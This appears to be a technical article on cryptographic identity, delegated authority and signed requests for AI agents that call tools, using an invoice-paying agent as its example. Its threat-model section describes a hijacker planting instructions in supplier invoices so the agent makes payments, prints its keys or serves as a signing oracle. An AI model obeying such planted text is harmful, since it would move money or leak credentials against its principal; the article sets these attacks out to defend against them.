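# Cryptographic identity and behavioural attestation for AI agents that call tools and services

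## What an agent can be asked to prove

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that works on a task in a loop, repeatedly planning a step, acting through a tool and taking in the outcome. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) defines agents by this loop. Companies already use agents to answer customers, write software and buy things. Each of these actions reaches a system whose owner has to decide whether to allow it. Cryptographic identity gives the owner evidence of which agent sent a request, by tying the request to a secret key that only one agent should hold. Attestation gives the owner signed evidence about the agent's software or, in behavioural attestation, about whether its actions stay within limits declared for its task.

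Most of the components of agent identity predate AI agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards, proposes treating an agent as another running program and reusing the credentials that cloud systems already issue to programs. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of public comments and a request for more, but no practice guide yet.

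### A tool call and the parties to it

A language model only produces text. For the text to have any effect, ordinary software has to read it, recognise a request such as "look up invoice 4471", carry out the request and put the result into the model's next input. This process is called a tool call, and the software that carries it out is called the harness.

Suppose a company rents an invoice agent from a software vendor. The agent runs on the vendor's server, reads the company's invoice database and calls a payment service to pay whatever is due. The company is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. The vendor is the host because it controls the server, and here it also wrote the harness. The model provider is often a third company, which the harness reaches over the network. The database and the payment service are relying services, which must each grant or refuse the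 agent access.

Kasselman and colleagues describe the traffic between these parties as a loop of six steps. For the invoice agent it runs like this:

1. The customer gives the harness a task: pay the approved invoices that fall due this week.
2. The harness sends the model the task, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier results.
3. The model returns text that names a tool and fills in the details.
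4. The harness attaches a credential and sends the request to the database or the payment service.
5. The service returns a result, which the harness adds to the model's input. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the work is done.
6. The harness reports back to the customer.

Everything a relying service can check about the caller comes from the harness at step 4. The model signs nothing and should not be able to. Kasselman and colleagues bar the model from any access to credentials, since an attacker who gets text into its input could otherwise get it to print them. A valid signature on a payment request is therefore evidence about the harness and its key, not about how the model came to request the payment. Step 5 is a weak point because text written by suppliers in their invoices goes straight into the model's input.

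### The cryptographic pieces

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns any input, from a one-line prompt to a large model file, into 256 bits. Changing one character of the input produces a very different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Comparing hashes is therefore a quick way to check that two files are identical, but it doesn't show whether the files are any good.

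A key pair consists of a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Computing the private key from the public key is not feasible. To sign a message m, the owner computes a digital signature s = Sign(private key, m). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, m, s), which returns "yes" only if s came from the matching private key and m has not changed. A "yes" proves that someone able to use the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the message is true or that the signer was authorised to use the key.

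A public key is just a long number, so the payment service needs evidence that it belongs to the invoice agent. A certificate provides this evidence through a statement, signed by an issuer, that a given public key belongs to a given name until a given date. This only works if the payment service already holds and trusts the issuer's public key.

A token is the corresponding object for permissions. It might allow the caller to read invoices and start payments for one customer until six o'clock. Some tokens carry an issuer's signature, while others are random strings that the service looks up in a table. A bearer token works for whoever holds a copy. With proof of possession, the issuer ties the token to a public key, and the sender has to produce a fresh signature with the matching private key, so a copy of the token is useless without that key.

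An eavesdropper could still record a signed request and send it again later. To prevent this, the payment service can generate an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and send it to the harness. The harness signs the nonce together with the request, say "pay €1,840 to supplier 12", and returns the signature along with its certificate. The service then checks the issuer's signature on the certificate, the certificate's expiry date, the harness's signature on the request, and that the nonce is the one it just sent. Because the service has only just generated the nonce, the signature must also be recent.

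### Four separate questions

Suppose all those checks pass. The payment service now knows which agent is calling, or at least whose key the caller can use. It does not know whether the customer allowed this agent to pay supplier 12, whether the program on the vendor's server is the one the customer approved, or whether the payment has anything to do with a real invoice. People tend to put all of this under "identity" or "trust", but there are four questions here:

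- Who is calling?
- What is the caller allowed to do?
- What software is running?
- What is that software actually doing?

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish four things that are called an agent's identity, and warn that confusing them leads to mismatched solutions. The invoice agent has a model, which unrelated agents may share. It has a configuration, which is the vendor's prompt and the tools the vendor has switched on. It is also a running process on a particular machine, perhaps one of a thousand identical processes, and it acts with authority delegated by the customer. A certificate for the process does not cover the configuration, so the vendor could rewrite the prompt and the certificate would still verify.

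The principal delegates permission to the agent. This permission is harder to set for an agent than for a script, because a script makes the same calls on every run, while an agent's calls depend on what the model returns at each step. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) pose as an open question how to grant an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. They give identification, authentication, authorisation, auditing and prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) separate headings, so they evidently do not expect one mechanism to cover all five.

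The most important gap for agents is between what they are permitted to do and what they actually do. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents on shared supercomputers, starting from a case in which an agent has genuine credentials and the user's own permissions, passes authentication and authorisation, and is still working for an attacker. Checking the software might not help either, since an attacker can plant instructions in a data file without changing any code. The paper proposes comparing what the agent does with limits set for its task, such as which files it may open and how much data it may send out. This catches an invoice agent that starts reading payroll records, but it would miss a fraudulent payment that fits inside the limits, so much depends on how strict the limits are.

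### Attester, verifier and relying party

The IETF already has a vocabulary for establishing what software is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how one machine can give another grounds for trusting it and defines three main roles.

The attester produces evidence, which is a set of claims about its own state, and normally signs it. For the invoice agent, the attester would be the vendor's server, and a typical claim would be a measurement, such as the hash of the harness code that the server loaded. The part of the attester that measures and signs has to be isolated from the part it measures, because otherwise bad software could report the hash of good software.

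The verifier checks the evidence against approved values and issues a signed attestation result. The relying party, which is the payment service in the example, applies its own policy to that result and decides what to allow. The payment service can therefore trust one verifier's key instead of having to know every processor type and every approved version of the harness.

The result can reach a relying party in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester obtains a result from the verifier and can show it to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester sends its raw evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. A passport saves a round trip when the agent calls many services, but it can go stale. A background check can expose details of the vendor's system to the payment service.

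A nonce proves that the attester signed the evidence recently, but the values in the evidence may date from when the machine started up. Birkholz and colleagues leave it to the attester to make sure those values are still current. The machine's state can also change immediately after signing.

The architecture lets one organisation play several roles. If the vendor runs both the server and the verifier, the payment service receives only the vendor's signed claim about its own software. That may be enough, but the payment service should know that it is relying on the vendor alone. Behavioural attestation has the same roles, but the evidence covers actions instead of code. In the system that Li and colleagues built, a monitor on each machine signs reports of what the agents do, and a central verifier compares the reports with the limits.

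### Five attackers

How much any of these checks is worth depends on who is trying to get past them. Five attackers cover most of the ground.

The outsider has no credentials. He knows the address of the payment service and can send it whatever he likes.

The credential thief has a copy of the invoice agent's API key, token or private key and uses it from his own machine. Such a copy is often not hard to get. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, notes that people leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and traces many serious incidents to lost long-lived tokens.

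The hijacker puts instructions where the genuine agent will read them, for instance in the small print of a supplier's invoice, and the agent follows them with its own valid credentials, so she doesn't need to steal anything. Li and colleagues list other attack routes, including a compromised tool that returns hidden instructions along with its normal output. If the harness signs every request the model generates, the hijacker can also use it as a signing oracle, getting signatures on requests of her choosing although the private key never leaves the server.

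The dishonest host controls the machine, and may be the vendor, a dishonest administrator or an intruder with administrator rights. On an ordinary server, it can read keys from memory, replace the prompt or the harness, and edit the logs afterwards. Birkholz and colleagues have this attacker in mind when they write that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract its attestation keys.

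A thief who steals the private key an issuer uses to sign certificates or tokens doesn't need the invoice agent. He can invent an agent and give it any permissions that issuer can grant, and every signature will verify because it was made with the issuer's real key. Similarly, a thief who steals an attestation key can forge evidence about software.

An attacker of one type can become another type. A hijacker who gets the agent to print its API key becomes a credential thief, and an intruder who takes over the issuer's server may obtain the issuer's key.

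### What a plain API key leaves open

An API key is a long random string that the payment service gives the customer and the harness sends with every request. It is the quickest way to connect the invoice agent to the service, but it provides poor evidence on all four questions.

According to NIST, static API keys do not prove who is calling, because any person or program with the string can make the call. Sharing a key makes this worse. If the invoice agent, a reporting script and two developers all use the same key, the payment service cannot tell which of them is calling. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys.

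A key usually gives an agent permission to do everything the account can do. The invoice agent only needs to pay approved invoices, but its key may also let it add new payees or change a supplier's bank details. Some services let an administrator restrict a key, which is worth doing, but the restricted key still doesn't show which task the customer delegated or for how long.

The key provides no evidence of which software is using it. The approved harness, last year's version with a known vulnerability, and a thief's laptop would all send the same string.

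The payment service gets, at most, a log entry as evidence of the agent's conduct. The trade outlet SC Media describes a similar case, in which an agent processes expense reports. The log records that a service account called the expenses system, but not whose expense prompted the call or which function the agent used. A fraudulent payment would leave the same kind of entry as an honest one. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the May 2026 government guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes compromised agents that approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit log. The guidance also recommends giving every agent a distinct identity with its own keys and certificates, as reported in GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*.

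Of the five attackers, the API key stops the outsider, who cannot guess a long random string. The credential thief can use the key until somebody notices and revokes it, which also cuts off the real agent and everything else that shares the key. The harness attaches the key to the hijacker's requests, and the dishonest host can read it off the disk. The issuer-key thief gains nothing, because no issuer signs an API key and the payment service just looks the string up in its own table. Certificates and signed tokens fix several of the faults above, but they introduce an issuer, whose key then becomes worth stealing.

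## Issuing an agent's identity and delegated authority

An issuer should sign a certificate for the invoice agent only if it can tell that the request comes from that agent. The vendor could give the harness a password to prove this, but then someone has to copy the password onto the server, and the password has the same faults as the API key it replaces. Engineers call this the "secret zero" problem. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) argues that if people have to copy a secret to wherever a program runs, they will eventually copy it somewhere they shouldn't.

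### A first credential without a password

The usual solution relies on facts that other parties can observe about a new process, such as which machine it runs on and which file it started from. SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open specification for naming programs on this basis, and SPIRE is software that issues the names. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, suggests SPIFFE as a model for AI agents because its credentials are short-lived and renew automatically.

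SPIRE consists of a central server, which acts as the issuer, and a small program on every machine. SPIRE's own name for that program is "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI, so "node helper" is a safer name here. For the invoice agent, the process goes like this:

1. The vendor's administrator registers a name on the SPIRE server, say `spiffe://vendor.example/customer-17/invoice-agent`, along with the conditions a process must meet to receive it. These might be a group of machines, a user account and the hash of the packaged program.
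2. A machine starts up. Its node helper fetches a statement, signed by the cloud provider, that identifies the machine. The SPIRE server checks the provider's signature and gives the helper a certificate of its own.
3. The harness starts and connects to the helper through a channel that only programs on the same machine can use. It presents no password.
4. The helper queries the operating system about the process at the other end of the channel. The answers come from the operating system, so the harness cannot invent them.
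5. If the answers match the conditions, the helper hands over a private key and a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate carries the registered name and the SPIRE server's signature, and by default it expires after an hour.
6. About halfway through that hour, the helper obtains a new key and certificate and passes them on. This continues until the process stops.

A valid certificate therefore proves that a process on a recognised machine recently met the registered conditions. The value of this proof depends on those conditions. If the administrator listed only a user account, any script running under that account can collect the invoice agent's certificate. A credential thief who copies the private key can use it for an hour at most, but an intruder who stays on the machine can get a new certificate as often as the harness does. The dishonest host can get one even more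 easily, because it controls the operating system that answers the helper's queries.

Otsuka and colleagues report the Non-Human Identity Management Group's view that every credential of this kind needs an owner of record. Otherwise, nobody may remember to delete the invoice agent's entry from the register when customer 17 cancels its contract. The approach does work at scale. Otsuka and colleagues cite Block, which runs SPIFFE in production with OAuth and the newer WIMSE formats.

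WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an IETF working group that is writing common formats for programs to identify themselves to one another across different systems. A program can carry a certificate or a workload identity token, which is a small signed document containing the program's name and public key. The platform still has to vouch for the new process, much as in SPIRE. *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* defines a "workload" as software that runs for a specific purpose, possibly as several instances, so one workload name could cover all thousand copies of the invoice agent. A vendor that wants to tell its customers apart must register a name for each customer.

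The payment service can't inspect the vendor's machines, so it would still have to trust the vendor's SPIRE server as an issuer before accepting the certificate. South considers this a serious limitation for agents, which often call services that share no infrastructure with their host.

### Names and changing keys

How widely an agent's identity can be used depends largely on the type of name it has, because the name determines whom a relying service has to trust and whether the agent can replace its key and still be recognised as the same agent.

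| Type of name | Example | Who vouches for it | After a key change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web domain | `https://vendor.example/agents/invoice` | Whoever controls the domain | The name stays; the owner publishes the new key |
| Workload path | `spiffe://vendor.example/customer-17/invoice-agent` | The issuer for that group of machines | The name stays; the issuer signs a new certificate |
| Hash of the public key | `sha256:9f3a…` | Nobody, as the name follows from the key | The name changes |
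| Decentralised identifier (DID) | `did:web:vendor.example:invoice` | Depends on the type of DID | Depends on the type of DID |

Domain names are the easiest to use between strangers, because the web's existing certificates let the payment service check that a file comes from `vendor.example`. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the access rules for a common way of connecting agents to tools, recommends this type of name for client programs. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents, where an agent publishes a card at a fixed address on its domain with its name, skills and login requirements. But a domain proves very little about its owner. Anyone can register one, and if the vendor lets its domain lapse, the next buyer can publish new keys under the old name.

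A workload path looks like a web address, but the web's certificate system does not cover it. Only a service that already holds the issuer's public key can verify the path, but the issuer can replace its keys every hour without anyone outside noticing.

If an agent's name is a hash of its public key, the payment service needs no issuer, so there is no issuer's key for a thief to exploit. The service hashes the public key that the caller presents, compares the result with its list and checks a signature. A thief who steals the agent's key can use its name indefinitely, and the only remedy is to remove that name from every list. Changing keys hourly would be impractical because the agent's name would change with each key and need new permissions.

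A DID is an identifier that software can use to look up a document of public keys, in a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A `did:web` name relies on a domain, and a `did:key` name is just an encoded public key, so they have the strengths and weaknesses of the types above. Other DIDs rely on a shared ledger, where the controller can record a new key under the old name. South suggests DIDs for agents that manage their own keys and deal with each other directly. The payment service would still need a reason to trust whoever controls the DID.

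### Delegation: one token exchange

A certificate for `customer-17/invoice-agent` doesn't show that anyone at customer 17 wants the agent to pay a supplier. The standard tool for delegating that authority is OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give one service access to her account at another. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller logs in to an authorization server and approves the request. The server then issues an access token to the calendar service, which never learns her password.

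Suppose Maria, who works in the customer's accounts department, has approved the invoice agent in this way. If the agent uses a token that names only Maria, the payment service can't distinguish the agent's requests from hers. South calls this impersonation and recommends replacing it with delegation, in which the token names both the user and the agent.

RFC 8693, which the IETF published in 2020 as OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, provides a way to get such a token. The harness sends the authorization server Maria's token as the "subject token" and its own workload identity token as the "actor token". It also names the service it intends to call and the permissions it needs. The server checks the signatures and expiry times, and then applies its own policy. In this case it should check that Maria approved this agent and that her approval covers the requested permissions. It then signs a new token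 with these fields:

| Field | Meaning | Invoice agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Issuer of the token | `auth.payments.example` | `auth.payments.example` |
| `sub` | Subject, whose authority the agent uses | `maria@customer.example` | `maria@customer.example` |
| `act` | Actor, who is using that authority | `invoice-agent` | `payment-checker`, with `invoice-agent` nested inside |
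| `aud` | Audience, the service that may accept the token | `api.payments.example` | `api.payments.example` |
| `scope` | Permissions | `payments:read payments:create` | `payments:read` |
| `exp` | Expiry | 14:15 | 14:05 |

The payment service verifies the issuer's signature, checks that `aud` contains its own address, and checks the expiry time and the scope. Without the audience check, any service that receives a token could reuse it elsewhere. A dishonest invoice database, for example, could take the token that the harness sent it and try it at the payment service. A thief can still use a copied token at the service it was issued for until it expires at 14:15, unless the authorization server also ties the token to the harness's key with a mechanism such as DPoP.

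The scope in this example, `payments:create`, allows a payment of any size to anyone. RFC 9396, another OAuth extension, lets a token specify details such as the payee and the amount. That would help against the hijacker, but somebody has to approve those details, and Maria may be using the agent to avoid reading every invoice.

The invoice agent now starts a sub-agent to find out which invoices the customer has already paid. The harness requests a new token from the authorization server, using the invoice agent's token as the subject token and the sub-agent's credential as the actor token, and asks only for `payments:read`. If the invoice agent handed over its own token, the sub-agent could also make payments. The last column of the table shows the new token. Someone who hijacks the sub-agent can see the customer's payment history but can't move money.

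RFC 8693 does not require the authorization server to issue a token with fewer permissions than the previous one, so any narrowing depends on the server. The nested names are also weaker evidence than they appear, because neither agent has signed the chain and the payment service must trust the authorization server's record of it. Under the RFC, services must consider only the current actor when making access decisions, and earlier actors are informational. The chain is therefore useful in a log after a fraud, but the standard doesn't allow a service to refuse a request because it distrusts an earlier agent.

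### Narrowing a token without the issuer

Every exchange requires a round trip to the authorization server, which adds up if an agent starts hundreds of sub-agents. As an alternative for looser networks, South describes token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, which a holder can restrict without contacting the issuer.

Macaroons do this with HMAC, a keyed hash that nobody can compute without the key. The payment service keeps a secret key K and issues a token with an identifier and the tag t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). To add the restriction "read only", the invoice agent computes t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "read only"), discards t₀ and passes the identifier, the restriction and t₁ to the sub-agent. The sub-agent can add "expires 14:05" by computing t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "expires 14:05"). It can't remove "read only", because that would require t₀, which it can't feasibly compute from t₁. The payment service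 knows K, so it can recompute the whole chain and enforce every restriction in it.

Delegated authority is hard to revoke. If Maria withdraws her approval, a central authorization server can refuse all further exchanges, though tokens already issued may work until they expire. With offline tokens, nobody has a list of who received a restricted copy. South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved and suggests capping the number of times a credential works, to limit the damage if revocation comes late. But services that receive different copies would have to share a counter to enforce that cap, which brings back some of the coordination that offline tokens avoid.

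Revocation can also remove too much access, for example when two departments have delegated work to the same sub-agent and only one wants to stop. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November 2026, describes a system called VERA that treats delegations as links in a graph, so a shared agent keeps its access after one link is removed as long as another independent path of authorisation remains valid. The survey also distinguishes choosing a scope from enforcing it. A language model may have chosen the original permissions badly, and cryptography only ensures that later agents in the chain can't add to them.

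### A delegation signed by the user

In a token exchange, the authorization server signs the statement that Maria delegated authority to the agent. South and colleagues propose that the user sign it herself. Their design uses three tokens. An ordinary ID token from a login service identifies the user. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can include its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two, for example by their hashes. It also states the agent's permitted scope and gives either an expiry time or an address for checking revocation. A service that trusts the login service can check all three together.

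South and colleagues illustrate the value of the agent-ID token with the example of a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal on a doctor's behalf. The portal gives it a patient's full file, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat that it didn't use all the available information. If the agent's credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a human. However, the portal would still be relying on whoever wrote the list of limitations, because a signature doesn't guarantee that the list is complete.

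The user's signature makes the record of consent stronger, but Maria needs a signing key and a safe place for it, which most people who click "Allow" today don't have. South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, a W3C format for signed claims that doesn't depend on a single login provider and lets the holder reveal only some of the claims. They expect combining these credentials with existing login systems to be more practical than replacing those systems completely, because the systems already have well-tested ways to renew and revoke tokens.

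The paper's advice on scope seems to me the most useful part for anyone building such a system today.

It separates limits on tasks ("pay this week's invoices") from limits on resources ("this database, read only"), and treats the resource limits as the foundation because ordinary software can enforce them exactly. A user describes what she wants in plain language, a model translates it into formal rules, and she reviews the rules before they take effect. The rules still limit the agent if an attacker later hijacks it, but the attacker can do anything they allow, which for the invoice agent includes making payments.

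### Long chains, tired users and shared agents

Both proposals work best when one person delegates to one agent for a limited job. Longer chains soon cross company boundaries. If the payment checker belongs to another vendor, the authorization server has to recognise that vendor's issuer, and the two companies have to agree on what `payments:read` means. An individual IETF draft proposes requirements for the WIMSE group on delegation between organisations, but does not specify a solution.

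A different problem with consent is the number of requests. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards whatever gets the most clicks. Within seconds, the agent could make hundreds of calls to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. If each call needs approval, the analyst will start clicking "yes" without reading. NIST also warns against "overusing Human-in-the-Loop approvals", as quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*.

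South's alternative is to approve a policy in advance, such as a spending limit, and to interrupt the user only when a request is unusual or risky. An existing OpenID protocol, CIBA, can send that request to the user's phone while the agent continues other work. The user sees fewer prompts, but the policy now has to distinguish risky requests from routine ones. A fraudulent invoice for a normal amount from a familiar supplier might not trigger a prompt.

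Agents that serve several people are harder to fit into the existing formats. Suppose the invoice agent sits in a chat channel with Maria, who can see salaries, and a warehouse manager, who can't. The token has a single `sub` field, and if it names Maria, the agent might post salary data where the manager can read it. South advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. Read strictly, this would limit the agent to what everyone in the channel is allowed to see, which could be almost nothing in a large channel. South found no popular protocol for shared agents in October 2025.

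### The specifications in late 2026

Many documents now propose solutions to parts of this problem, but their standing varies a lot. Anyone can post a draft at the IETF, and it expires after six months unless it is updated. When a working group adopts a draft, its engineers agree to develop it together, but they may still change it completely. OAuth 2.0 and its token exchange extension are published standards. OAuth 2.1, which consolidates and tightens OAuth 2.0, is still a working-group draft.

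WIMSE is at the same intermediate stage. In June 2026, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven working-group drafts and no published standard. A proposal to apply WIMSE to AI agents was only an individual draft. SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol are specifications from open-source projects, so their influence depends on how many people use them.

#### Model Context Protocol

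The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a client inside the harness to servers that offer tools. Its current rules, dated 28 July 2026, make authorization optional but prescribe OAuth 2.1 for servers reached over the web. If a client calls a protected server without a token, the server refuses the request and directs the client to the right authorization server. The client identifies itself there and opens a browser window for the user's approval. It then receives a one-time code, which it exchanges for an access token.

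The client must commit to a random secret at the start of this exchange and reveal it at the end, so that a thief who intercepts the code can't redeem it. The client must also name the server the token is for. That server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass the client's token on to other services. A change listed by Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids clients from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another.

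Earlier versions of MCP relied on dynamic registration, which let any program register itself with a server. South objected that this produced many anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer. A web address is now the preferred client name under the new rules, and dynamic registration remains only for compatibility.

Two gaps remain for the invoice agent. First, the client's name identifies a piece of software, which South considers insufficient to identify an agent. Second, the access token is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it. Programs that run tools locally instead take their credentials from the machine's environment, and in practice these can be API keys.

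MCP's procedure for adding permissions is also somewhat at odds with its advice to request few. When a token lacks a permission, the server names the missing one, and the client requests a new token with that permission plus all those it requested before. This saves the user from repeated prompts, but over a long task the agent's authority can only grow unless the client starts again.

#### AAuth and the Agent Identity Protocol

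Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, designed AAuth as a new protocol instead of an extension to OAuth. Every running agent gets its own key and a name such as `aauth:invoice-17@vendor.example`. An agent provider, here the vendor, signs a token that links the two. The agent signs every request, so none of its tokens is a bearer token. It doesn't have to register with a service before the first call.

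In the simplest variant, the payment service bases its decision on the agent's name alone. Hardt then adds a "person server", which the customer chooses and which represents them to everyone else. When the invoice agent tries to make a payment, the payment service gives it a signed description of the access it needs. The agent takes this to the person server, which handles the customer's consent and returns a token for the payment service. In another variant, the payment service also has its own access server, which applies the service's policy.

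Unlike in token exchange, once AAuth's person server is involved, the tokens that the payment service reads identify the customer but not the agent. This protects the customer's privacy, but the payment service cannot block one misbehaving agent by name. AAuth also makes the person server an attractive target, since anyone who stole its signing key could fake the consent of every customer it represents. Draft 11 of AAuth, published on 25 September 2026, is still an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF.

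*Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) uses a registry instead. The principal registers the agent's public key, and the registry returns a permanent name combining the registry's web address and a random number. The agent signs each tool call, and a proxy looks up the agent's key and checks the call against a policy, then allows it, refuses it or holds it for a human. When the principal revokes the agent, the registry notifies the proxies so that they stop relying on stored copies of the agent's record.

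The agent keeps its name when its key changes, and the registry keeps the old keys for checking past logs. The draft authenticates a key change with the agent's current private key, which is a weak point because a thief who has that key could apparently register one of his own and lock out the real agent. The principal would then have to revoke the whole identity. The field that identifies the accountable person or company is marked as needing further work. This, too, is an individual draft, and its first version was set to expire on 17 September 2026.

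#### Government work

NIST has not chosen among these designs. Its February 2026 *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promises support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity, but sets no technical requirements. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the centre in charge has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language.

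NIST gave more specific advice on 27 October, when it published ten design tenets for agent identity systems, drawing on more than 600 responses to the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. Systems should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

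US intelligence agencies face the same problem. They have been moving to "zero trust", under which users and devices must prove their identity repeatedly and get only the access they need. Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said in August 2026 that agents had upended this approach because an agent working independently needs broad access. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) describes the emerging requirement as a digital birth certificate for agents as well as people and devices. Cossa said the government had no unified identity system across agencies to provide this, and his office planned to start piloting an identity service in the autumn.

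## Proving possession of a key on each request

The invoice agent's access token is a bearer token, so anyone who has a copy can use it. Every system that handles the token on its way to the payment service has a copy, including the gateway in front of the service. Copies also end up in the gateway's logs and perhaps in an error report that a developer pastes into a support ticket.

With proof of possession, a copied token isn't enough, because each request also needs a signature from a private key that doesn't have to be sent. The harness computes s = Sign(private key, r ‖ t ‖ n), where r is the request, t is the current time, n is a nonce and ‖ means "followed by". The harness picks the nonce itself, so it doesn't have to wait for one from the service. The service checks that the signature is valid, t is recent and n is new. A thief who finds a signed request in the same logs can't turn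 it into a payment of his own, though he may be able to resend it before it expires.

Engineers have built this idea into HTTP requests, into OAuth tokens, and into the encrypted connection that carries both.

### Building a signed request

An HTTP request has a method (GET to read, POST to submit), an address, some named headers and often a body. Signing the raw bytes would not work well, because gateways may legitimately reorder headers or convert the request to another version of HTTP. *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421; Backman, Richer and Sporny) lets the signer choose which parts to cover. The signer and the service each build the same short text, called the signature base, from those parts, and the signature applies to that text.

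RFC 9421 leaves open which parts to sign and where to find the key. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is settling these two questions for bots and agents that visit websites. Sites now recognise such visitors by their User-Agent header, which anyone can fake, or by their IP address, which often belongs to a cloud company with many customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a signature on every request instead, along with a web address where the agent publishes its public keys.

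Suppose the invoice agent pays supplier 12 at 14:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. Before signing, the request looks like this, with long values shortened:

```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJh…
Content-Type: application/json

{"payee": "supplier-12", "amount": "1840.00", "currency": "EUR"}
```

RFC 9421 has no component for the body, so the harness hashes the body and puts the result in a header called `Content-Digest`. It then builds the signature base:

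```
"@method": POST
"@authority": api.payments.example
"@path": /payments
"authorization": Bearer eyJh…
"content-digest": sha-256=:mEk3…7Zc=:
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://invoice-agent.vendor.example"
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "authorization"
  "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
  ;created=1796133600;expires=1796133660;nonce="q7Rk…"
  ;keyid="poqk…8r0U";tag="web-bot-auth"
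```

The `@authority` component is the host that should receive the request. The final entry lists the covered components in order, followed by the signature's details. The two times, in seconds since 1970, are a minute apart. The `keyid` is a hash, or thumbprint, of the public key. Since the signature covers this entry too, an attacker can't extend the expiry time or drop a component from the list.

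The harness signs the text with Ed25519, a common signature algorithm, and adds four headers to the request:

```
Content-Digest: sha-256=:mEk3…7Zc=:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://invoice-agent.vendor.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "authorization"
  "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1")
  ;created=1796133600;expires=1796133660;nonce="q7Rk…"
  ;keyid="poqk…8r0U";tag="web-bot-auth"
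Signature: sig1=:k9Vd…Aw==:
```

`Signature-Input` tells the payment service how to rebuild the signature base, and `Signature-Agent` tells it where to find the key. Adding `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory` to that address gives the location of the key directory, a small file:

```
{"keys": [{"kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "kid": "poqk…8r0U",
  "x": "JrQL…D0bs", "use": "sig"}]}
```

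Here `x` is the public key. The agent's identity stays the same when the vendor changes keys because it is the directory's address. A domain has only one directory at this location, so the vendor in the example gives the invoice agent its own subdomain.

The signature on this request covers much more than Web Bot Auth requires. The required parts are the host (or the full address), the `Signature-Agent` entry, the creation and expiry times, the `keyid` and the tag. Meunier and Major note that an unexpired signature over the host alone works with any method, path or body sent to that host. They kept the minimum low because most bots only fetch pages, and requiring a body hash would force agents to hold each body in memory before sending it. That is reasonable for a crawler, but a payment service should refuse any signature that leaves out the body hash.

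### Checking it

The payment service now goes through these steps:

1. It reads the headers, picks the signature tagged `web-bot-auth` and finds the `Signature-Agent` entry with the same label, `sig1`.
2. It checks that the signature covers every component it insists on, and that the current time lies between `created` and `expires`.
3. It looks up the public key under both the directory's address and the `keyid`. If it has no copy, it fetches the directory over HTTPS, without following redirects.
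4. It rebuilds the signature base from the request as it arrived.
5. It runs Verify(public key, signature base, signature).
6. It hashes the body and compares the result with `Content-Digest`. Without this step, as Backman and colleagues warn, an attacker could swap the body and leave the old hash in place.
7. It checks that the nonce is new and records it. Doing this after step 5 keeps forged requests from filling up its memory.
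8. It checks that the access token belongs to the agent that signed the request.

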